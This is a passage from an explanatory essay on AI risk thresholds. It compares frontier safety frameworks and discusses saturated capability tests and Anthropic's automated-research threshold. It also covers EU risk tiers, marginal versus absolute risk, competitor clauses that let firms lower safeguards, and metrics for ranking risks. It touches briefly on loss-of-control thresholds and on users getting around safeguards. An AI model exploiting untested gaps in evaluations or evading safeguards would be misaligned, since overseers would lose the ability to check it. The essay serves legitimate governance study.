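False alarms harm people who would have benefited from the model, and staff who have seen several may ignore the next one. But a false alarm immediately loses the company sales, while most of the harm from a missed danger falls on people outside the company. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore set its threshold too high. It may also be tempted to change the threshold after a model crosses it. Mowshowitz expects companies to rewrite or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He would prefer them to honour it even then.

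A company can lean towards false alarms by acting without proof. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary, but said the finding had made the company's work on safeguards during training more urgent.

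"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for severe harms, but it works only while some test can still rule the danger out. Models that pass every available capability test will always trigger the standard.

### Six frameworks compared

Most companies describe their thresholds in words and describe the tests in other documents. The table compares six frameworks: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework, and a framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese developer. The last four rows describe editions from 2025, and developers revise these documents often. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

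| Developer and version | Risk areas | Form of threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | "High" if a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm; "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI; automated research | Descriptions of ability or use, with numbers for automated research | Company plans for each threshold, plus recommendations for the whole industry |
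| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | "Critical capability levels" in words, with earlier alert thresholds on tests | Security measures, and a reviewed safety argument before release |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Whether a model significantly helps with, or uniquely enables, a catastrophic scenario | No release at "high" risk; a halt to development at "critical" |
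| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | Maximum rates of bad behaviour on tests | No deployment until the rates are low enough |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Includes cyber, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of control | "Yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk | Restricted use past yellow; a halt past red |

None of these entries contains a probability of harm. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines correspond to the trigger in the fraud example, since each comes before the level the developer is really worried about. OpenAI's "High" level is more than an early warning for "Critical", because it is tied to its own kind of harm and its own response.

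OpenAI's wording leaves a lot open to interpretation. A model that writes phishing emails slightly faster and one that lets a beginner shut down a power grid both amplify an existing route to harm. The tests would show which OpenAI means, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, found almost nothing about them in the framework itself. Readers have to look in the system cards, the reports that accompany each model.

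xAI's limits are the easiest to check. For example, the company would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with a weapon. But this measures the model's willingness to help, with safeguards in place, and not what it is able to do. It is also less reassuring than it sounds. If someone words a question in 20 different ways, and each wording has a 5% chance of an answer, the chance of getting at least one answer is 64%. The figure might still be acceptable if the answers were of little use to an attacker. Without a risk model, nobody can tell, so a measurable threshold isn't necessarily one that limits risk.

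### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

A model meets Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it can substitute for scarce human experts.

The threshold for automated research is meant to identify the point at which AI starts to speed up its own development dramatically. Anthropic says the threshold applies in principle to any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy or robotics. For now, the company says it will evaluate only AI research, partly because it expects AI research to be easier to assess than other fields. Anthropic can reach the threshold in either of two ways.

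Models meet the *replacement* test if they could do the work of all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, the models would have to do the same work for at most $5 billion. Models that could do it for $100 billion would not count, presumably because nobody would use them that way. A fall in price alone, such as from $8 billion a year to $4 billion, could therefore take Anthropic across the threshold.

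The *pace* test asks whether AI is progressing at twice the normal rate, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. Because progress multiplies, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient:

3 × 3 = 9 times the effective scale in a normal year
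9 × 9 = 81 times in a year at double the rate

Doubling researchers' productivity is much easier than doubling the pace of progress. If researchers produce twice as many ideas but have no more computers to test them on, progress might speed up by only a fifth.

Anthropic adds several conditions. The new rate has to be double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computers, accounts for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. An expected doubling counts as well as an observed one, so Anthropic doesn't have to wait for the doubling to appear in its data.

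The July 2026 version also settled how to treat a case in which a chip shortage halves the rate of progress from other sources and AI doubles what remains. Total progress is then the same as before, although half of it depends on AI. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, reasoning that a slowdown elsewhere could keep offsetting the help from AI.

That is reasonable if runaway acceleration is the only concern. But a company that relies on AI for half of its progress has given a great deal of work to systems that people may not fully understand, whatever its total rate of progress. Anthropic covers some of this risk with its separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which depends on how much people rely on a system and what it can access.

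Anthropic has reworded the pace test at least twice since February 2026 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### What happened when the tests saturated

A test *saturates* when models do so well on it that it no longer measures the differences between them. If one model solves 48 of 50 tasks and its successor solves 49, the successor might be slightly better or ten times better. A low score is good evidence that a model is below a threshold, but a high score on an easy test doesn't show whether the model has crossed it.

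By February 2026, Anthropic had reached this point with most of its tests of autonomous work. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. These staff know the models well and may notice weaknesses that no test covers. But their employer's plans depend on their answers, and people can misjudge how much a tool speeds up their own work.

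The outside evaluator METR (2026) also could not put an upper limit on a model's abilities. In June it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but it would have needed more hard tasks to set a limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because Mythos 5 had chosen poor measures of success and concentrated on the wrong information in a more open-ended research task.

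Less than three months later, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from what Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own. This evidence is broader than results from 38 software tasks, but it makes an outside evaluation depend on the company being evaluated.

Tests of individual models were no longer much use, so attention moved to the pace of AI progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and The Next Web noted that the company's clearest evaluations no longer registered gains in ability. METR saw a private version of the report. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97.

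Nobody can measure progress well enough to distinguish a 1.97-fold acceleration from a twofold one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

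METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The two judgements are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, like the 24% in the fraud example. A company can cross such a threshold while its risk is still acceptable, but nobody has said how far beyond it the risk becomes unacceptable.

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

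Deciding by expectation can make a threshold trigger earlier. By the time faster progress shows up in a new model, the research behind it is already done. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. A threshold that required proof from finished models would therefore have triggered late.

But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than test scores. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

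Harder tests would help, but they may not stay useful for long. In late November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to do much of this derivation. Under Commitment 4, a company must decide in advance how it will judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable. For the four risks that the Code specifies, such as cyber offence, the company must define measurable *risk tiers* in terms of model capabilities, though it can add other measures, including estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

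If the Code required tiers for the fraud example, the company could put scores below 24% in the lowest tier, scores from 24% to 33% in the middle tier, and scores above 33% in the highest. It would also have to explain which safeguards each tier requires and why a model with those safeguards is acceptable.

The company then applies the tiers with a safety margin. The Code lists three kinds of uncertainty that the margin should allow for:

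- The source of the risk may change, for example if a model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities. The accuracy of similar assessments in the past is relevant here.
- The safeguards may fail, for example because users get around them or someone switches them off.

In the fraud example, the 9-point margin covers the first two of these but not safeguard failures. A company that relies on a filter to make a score of 28% acceptable would need an additional margin in case the filter fails.

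Finally, the company decides whether to continue developing, releasing or using the model, which it may do only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then reassess the risks.

The Code's requirement for an unreached tier is hard to meet when a company's models have already passed all its tests for a risk. No higher score is left to define the tier, so the company has to build a harder test or find another measurable sign of danger rather than rely on judgement alone.

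The Code's main weakness is that each company chooses its own tiers and decides what is acceptable. One company's middle tier could be another's highest, and both could comply. Common tiers would make their models comparable, much as a laboratory's biosafety level means roughly the same thing in different countries. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo et al., 2025) describes an attempt to lay the groundwork, in which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss how tiers from other fields could be adapted to advanced AI. They did not produce a finished standard, and under any standard, a tier tied to a particular test would go out of date once models score near the maximum on it.

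### How the frameworks scored on risk tolerance

SaferAI's December 2025 study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, is the most detailed check on whether companies derive their thresholds from a level of acceptable risk. The study scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

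SaferAI's researchers call a company's risk threshold its *risk tolerance*, and they expect the company to set pairs of limits based on it. The first limit in each pair is a level of some sign of risk, and the second is how well safeguards must work once a model reaches that level. In the fraud example, a pair might be "if the model fools 24% of volunteers, the filter must block 90% of fraudulent requests". A risk model should show that each pair keeps the remaining risk within the company's tolerance.

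All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions, even qualitative ones. The researchers scored numerical tolerances separately, so a company could get some credit for describing its tolerance in words. OpenAI scored 0% on the numerical criterion because it put a number only on severity.

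The exact percentages deserve caution because SaferAI's staff helped write the risk management framework from which the study takes its criteria, and some of the scoring is subjective. The scores also measure whether a company has written down a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34% score refers to an older document.

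A company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. It would score 75% in governance, which covers areas such as audits and the duties of the board, but only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerance. Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but they would find little to copy on risk tolerance. The study suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

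### The companies' case against numbers

Companies make a similar argument. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. After trying to do so in its first policy, it concluded that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The Frontier Model Forum's complaint about the lack of accident data supports the same argument, as does the worry about false precision.

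These are strong reasons not to tie a threshold to one test score for years, and the saturated tests of 2026 support them. They do much less to justify leaving a risk tolerance unstated, because a tolerance is a decision about how much harm is acceptable, which a company can make without any data about its models.

A company sets a risk tolerance in practice whenever it decides that its safeguards are good enough. As the SaferAI researchers argue, stating the tolerance makes it obvious if the company later weakens its standards. This is a reason to state one, even though the companies could object that a limit nobody can check is useless and may give the public false confidence.

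Companies may also avoid numbers to make violations of their own frameworks harder to prove. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each such violation. It is still legally unclear what counts as one, but exceeding a numerical limit would be easier to prove than breaking a promise to keep risk "acceptable". The fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, but a public finding that it had exceeded its own limit for catastrophic risk might matter more.

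A risk tolerance can be useful even when estimates are very uncertain. Anthropic's estimate for novel biological weapons ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. If its tolerance were 1 in 100,000, even the lowest estimate would be too high. If it were 1 in 10, even the highest estimate would be acceptable. Only if the tolerance fell within the range would it be unclear whether the risk was acceptable. Anthropic has published the range but not a tolerance, so readers can't tell which case applies.

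## Absolute risk and added risk

A company can apply its risk tolerance to *absolute risk*, the total risk, or to *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. In the fraud example, criminals who impersonate chief executives steal $100 million a year without AI and $180 million with the company's model. The absolute risk is $180 million and the marginal risk is $80 million. If a rival's model had already raised losses to $170 million, the company's model would add only $10 million. A company that tolerates $50 million of added fraud would hold its model back in the first case and release it in the second, although losses would reach $180 million in both.

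*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls the use of marginal risk sensible in general. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are too rare to give reliable absolute probabilities. It is also the only part of the risk that a decision about one release can change. The distinction matters less for loss of control, which has no baseline, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes. This risk can't exist without an AI system, so all of it is added risk.

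### Four baselines

Companies and researchers mostly use four baselines. SaferAI's risk models start from a world without AI. Anthropic uses an earlier date in its threshold for novel weapons, and its example is a world with only the best models of 2023. A company can also compare a model with the company's previous one or with rivals' models.

Suppose a company releases a model only if it raises the yearly chance of a serious cyberattack by no more than 10% over the baseline, and a new model would raise that chance to 1.61%.

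| Baseline | Yearly chance | Increase with the new model | 10% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 61% | Fail |
| An earlier date, with one weak model available | 1.1% | 46% | Fail |
| The company's last model | 1.464% | 10% | Pass |
| A rival's model with the same abilities and safeguards | 1.61% | 0% | Pass |

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, count technology from 2023 as pre-AI, so they would call the first two baselines "pre-AI". A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers don't consistently say which kind of baseline they use, so a reader told that a model "adds little risk" may not know which row of the table applies.

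Both kinds of baseline are valid. The first row measures how much danger AI has created so far, and the last measures what one more release would change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) defends using the second kind for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If such a model only provides what is already cheap and easy to get, its added risk is minimal, and a release well below the frontier needs only light measures. But the framework acknowledges that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

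A baseline of existing models also tends to rise. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most frameworks compare new models with existing AI, and warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* adds that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but can't recall one that people have downloaded. Each dangerous open-weight release therefore raises the baseline permanently.

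### How small increases add up

The 1.61% in the table is what five releases produce if each one raises the chance by 10% over what is already available:

1% × 1.1⁵ = 1.61%

Every release passes the test and no single decision looks reckless, but after 20 releases the chance would be 6.7%. The outcome depends on how the company words the rule.

| Rule for each release | After 5 releases | After 20 releases |
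|---|---|---|
| At most 10% above what is available | 1.61% | 6.7% |
| At most 0.1 percentage points above what is available | 1.5% | 3% |
| At most 10% above a world without AI | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| No increase over what is available | 1% | 1% |

The second rule uses percentage points, as Koessler and colleagues do in their example of a risk threshold. This keeps the steps from growing, but the total can still grow unless the rule fixes the baseline or bans any increase.

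The last rule is close to GAMAB, a European transport rule named from the French for "globally at least as good", which says a new system may add no more risk than the state of the art. Applied to AI, it would hold the risk steady, but it would block almost any model with new dangerous abilities unless better safeguards made up for them. It also would not reverse an increase that had already happened.

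The AI researcher David Krueger, in *marginal risk is bs*, points out that a company can pass a marginal test without slowing down by splitting its progress into smaller releases. Raising the chance from 1% to 1.61% would fail the test in one release but pass in five. A limit on the increase per year would close this loophole for one company, but Krueger hasn't seen anyone propose one. Even with such a limit, the increases from many companies would add up. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, the total rises by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year.

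### When every company points to the others

Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, and a gang needs only one model without a filter to carry out an attack. The yearly chance of the attack is 1% if all three models have filters and 5% otherwise. None has one now. Each company's analysts report that adding a filter to their own model would leave the chance at 5%, because the gang would use another company's model.

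All three reports are correct. Each company's added risk is zero, yet together the companies have raised the chance by four percentage points. Each report treats the other two companies' behaviour as fixed, which is reasonable for a company deciding alone. If the three decided together, they could bring the chance back down to 1%.

A commenter on Krueger's post worked through a more extreme version. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three, so the third developer adds only 2.9 percentage points. But any of the three can call itself the third, and if each accepts responsibility for only 2.9 points, together they account for less than 9 of the 89 points.

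Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every operator liable.

The claim that others would cause the harm anyway can also be plainly false. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold:

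- Criminals know about the rival's dangerous model. They may instead try a famous one first, and give up if it refuses.
- They can switch to it easily. A model that needs its own servers is harder to use than a website.
- They gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues consider this one unlikely, because two models can have complementary strengths.

The argument hardly works for accidents. If bad medical advice from a chatbot kills one user in a million each year, a rival with 100 million users causes 100 deaths. A second company with as many users and equally weak safeguards causes another 100, for a total of 200. Krueger makes the same point about laboratories that work with dangerous viruses. If one careless laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the chance over a year is 11%. With a second such laboratory, it is 21%.

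### Clauses about competitors

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a safety framework in October 2025 referred, openly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Anthropic, whose policy has since changed, was one. These were the other five:

| Company | What it compares a model with | What depends on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival's model that has reached "High" or "Critical" without comparable safeguards | Whether OpenAI can lower its own safeguards |
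| Google DeepMind | Public models with similar abilities and weaker security | How strongly it protects the model |
| Meta | A world without "this particular model" | Whether the model counts as "critical" |
| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Whether the model has reached a capability level |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model has reached a threshold |

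If two companies release equally dangerous models, then on a literal reading of Meta's wording neither model is critical, because either one could enable a catastrophe without the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

OpenAI sets the most explicit conditions. It must rigorously confirm that the rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. These conditions would prevent a full race to the bottom, but they could still allow a large reduction in safeguards. If OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and the rival blocks 50%, OpenAI could go down to 51% and still be more protective. The change would also have to avoid a "meaningful" increase in risk,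 but the framework doesn't define that word with a number.

Confirming the facts would also be difficult, because a company would have to test a model it doesn't control and judge safeguards that its rival may keep secret. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. A company also has a commercial reason to overestimate the danger of a rival's model, because doing so would let it relax its own safeguards.

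Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more people. A competitor clause sets the standard by the rival with the weakest protections, rather than by the state of the art as GAMAB does.

### What Anthropic requires of itself

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it broadened this exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Before the 2026 rewrite, Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards that it could weaken if rivals didn't match them. It now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it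 has a clear lead.

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Extra duties apply if it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by this kind of argument. Its risk report must then cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
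- how much the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits come from keeping its models or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the added risk is small. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally make the decision. But if the argument that the added risk is small plays a "major role" in it, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report.

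The admission is the most useful of these requirements, because a company can't hide a dangerous total behind a small increase if it has to publish both. But Anthropic itself decides whether the absolute risk is high and whether an argument played a major role. The word "unavoidably" also covers risk that companies could avoid by agreement. In the example of the three filters, each company would call the risk from the other two unavoidable.

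Anthropic's other commitments depend on where its competitors stand. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
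| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

This list omits the likely situation in which a competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic does not commit to delaying in that case, though it says it would strongly consider pausing. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

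### The argument against stopping alone

A company that relies on marginal risk claims that it adds little harm. Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that stopping alone could leave the world less safe. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The risk of catastrophe depends on all the leading developers.
2. If a careful company stopped, the others would carry on.
3. The careful company would fall behind, and lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry.
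4. The companies that overtook it would be less careful.

Few people dispute the first premise, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Krueger counts between three and ten frontier developers, so one company's share of the total risk is roughly a tenth to a third. If the total chance of human extinction were 1% a year, a tenth of that would be 1 in 1,000 a year, which few people would call acceptable.

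The second premise is a prediction about rivals, and the evidence is mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that pausing AI development is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Yet he describes other companies copying Anthropic's safety practices after recruits said those practices had drawn them to Anthropic. A pause is a much bigger sacrifice than most practices, so rivals may be less willing to copy it. But Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that the risks are serious, and could have prompted collective action. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its training and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace AI development.

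A small chance that others follow can decide the matter. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 2% if everyone continues. If the careful company stops and nobody follows, the risk rises to 2.1%, because the world loses its safety research. If the others do follow, the risk falls to 1%. With q as the chance that they follow, stopping is safer if

2.1% − 1.1% × q < 2%, or q > 9%

These numbers are invented, and a larger loss from falling behind would raise the 9%. But the argument depends on an estimate of this kind, and to say "the others would carry on" is to assume that q is zero.

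The third premise depends on how long the company stops. A permanent halt would probably end its influence, but a delay of weeks might not. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic postponed a release by six weeks in November 2026. Amodei says a company can still influence others when it isn't in the lead, though less strongly. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so some of the danger the careful company wants to guard against comes from its own success.

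The fourth premise is the hardest for a company to judge about itself. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, but the belief gives all five a reason to continue. Outside assessors can help, but they would have to compare the companies with one another, and most of what they see is confidential.

Krueger also objects on moral grounds. He doubts that most people would accept "everyone else is doing it" from someone who puts everybody's life at risk, even though it is sometimes an acceptable excuse. A defender can reply that refusing to take part isn't virtuous if it gets more people killed. That reply works only if all four premises hold, and it doesn't help a company whose only claim is that its added risk is small.

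Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a company shouldn't stop *alone*. How to get companies to stop together depends on what each one wants. Axios's headline compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company prefers to continue whatever the others do, so only enforcement can stop them. Krueger suggests that if a single project is dangerous enough, the situation is closer to a *stag hunt*, in which each company would rather stop as long as the others do too. Companies would then mainly need proof of what their rivals are doing. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors suits a stag hunt but would do little in a prisoner's dilemma.

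Early in 2026, Williams and Freund argued that if the core problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They thought it was doing less than its own reasoning called for. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and embedded outside evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Such a law would bind competitors in the United States, but slowing developers in China would take international coordination, which he also calls for.

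## Metrics for ranking risks

Companies rank risks by comparing them with one another, usually because they can't work on all of them at once. Judging whether a risk is acceptable instead involves comparing it with a limit. Ziosi and colleagues describe deciding whether to accept or mitigate a risk as separate from deciding which risks to mitigate first.

A ranking compares risks only with one another, so the highest-ranked risk can be acceptable and the lowest can be far over its limit. If a risk is over its limit, the company has to reduce it or withhold the model, however low it ranks. The ranking helps the company decide where the rest of its staff and money should go.

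### Three risks and five metrics

Suppose a company's model creates these three risks, after safeguards:

| Risk | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A. Bad medical advice | Certain | 200 |
| B. A cyberattack on hospitals | 1% | 10,000 |
| C. A pandemic started with the model's help | 0.01% | 5 million |

The five common metrics do not all rank the same risk highest. In the formulas, p is the yearly probability and S is the number of deaths, though any unit of severity would work.

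| Metric | Formula | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | p × S | 200 | 100 | 500 | C, A, B |
| Average harm in the worst 1% of years | S if p is at least 1%, otherwise p × S ÷ 1% | 200 | 10,000 | 50,000 | C, B, A |
| Failure-mode priority number | Severity score × likelihood score × detection score | 300 | 160 | 160 | A, then B and C tied |
| Likelihood-severity grid | Look up the cell for p and S | Medium | Medium | Medium | All tied |
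| Harm averted per dollar | (Expected harm before − after) ÷ cost | 100 per $10 million | 50 per $10 million | 25 per $10 million | A, B, C |

### Expected harm

Ranking by expected harm puts the pandemic first, although it has only a 1% chance of happening in the next century. Expected harm is the right metric for a company that counts every death equally, whether people die one at a time or all at once, and is reasonably confident in its probabilities.

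The second condition is hard to meet for C. If C's yearly chance is 0.001% rather than 0.01%, its expected harm is 50 deaths and it ranks last. It falls behind A at 0.004% and behind B at 0.002%. The top of Anthropic's range for a similar risk, novel biological weapons, was 400 times the bottom, so no current method can reliably distinguish 0.01% from 0.004%.

A company that can't choose between two probability estimates should average them. If 0.01% and 0.001% are equally likely to be right, C's expected harm is (500 + 50) ÷ 2 = 275 deaths, and C still ranks first.

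The ranking also depends on how the company divides up its list. If it enters the pandemic as ten separate routes, each with a 0.001% chance, each route has an expected harm of 50 and all ten rank below A and B, even though their total is still 500. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a frontier AI risk may have no single dominant scenario, only a family of interacting ones, so a company could easily split up a risk this way without noticing. The company can avoid this mistake by adding up related entries before ranking them.

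### Average harm in the worst years

Banks and insurers use conditional value at risk, which here is the average over the worst 1% of years. In those years, bad medical advice still kills 200 people. The cyberattack happens in all of them, so its average is 10,000 deaths. The pandemic happens in one in a hundred of them, so its average is 5 million ÷ 100 = 50,000 deaths.

This metric would change a company's choice between A and B. It ranks the cyberattack above bad advice, although bad advice kills twice as many people on average. Someone could defend this ranking by arguing that 10,000 deaths in a week would overwhelm hospitals and undermine public order, while the same number spread over 50 years would not. But a company that follows this ranking will, on average, accept more deaths to avoid a concentrated disaster.

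The metric is less useful for comparing catastrophes. For any single event with a chance of 1% or less, it equals 100 times the expected harm, so it ranks B and C in the same order as expected harm does. A 1% chance of 50,000 deaths would get the same value as the pandemic.

To give more weight to the largest events, a company could square the number of deaths and rank risks by p × S². The Dutch limit for nuclear plants has the same effect. The pandemic then outweighs the cyberattack by a factor of 2,500, compared with a factor of five under expected harm. However, extreme scenarios then dominate the ranking. A 1 in 10 billion chance of killing 5 billion people would tie with C, and nobody can estimate a chance that small.

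### The failure-mode priority number

Engineers who carry out a failure mode analysis often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood, and for how hard it would be to detect in time. They multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000. The scores for the three risks might be:

- A: 5 × 10 × 6 = 300
- B: 8 × 4 × 5 = 160
- C: 10 × 2 × 8 = 160

The detection score is the best part of the method, because the other metrics don't score detection separately. It could change which fault a company fixes first. If two faults in a test network are equally likely and equally harmful, but only one sets off an alarm, the company should fix the silent one first.

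The arithmetic does not work for risks as different as these three because the scores are *ordinal*, which means they give an order but not distances. The pandemic's 10 for severity is twice the 5 for bad advice, but it stands for 25,000 times as many deaths. One reviewer could also break the tie between B and C by persuading the others to change the pandemic's detection score by one point. A 7 would lower its total to 140 and put it last, while a 9 would raise it to 180.

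*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing ordinal scores with probability distributions and *ratio scales*, on which twice the number means twice the amount. Death counts and dollar amounts are examples of ratio scales.

### The likelihood-severity grid

The *risk matrix*, a grid of likelihood against severity, is probably the most familiar of these tools. The company sorts likelihood and severity into bands and gives each combination a rating, often coloured green, yellow or red.

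| Chance per year | Under 1,000 deaths | 1,000 to 100,000 deaths | Over 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Medium (A) | High | High |
| 0.1% to 10% | Low | Medium (B) | High |
| Under 0.1% | Low | Low | Medium (C) |

The standard critique is by Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, and the grid above illustrates most of it.

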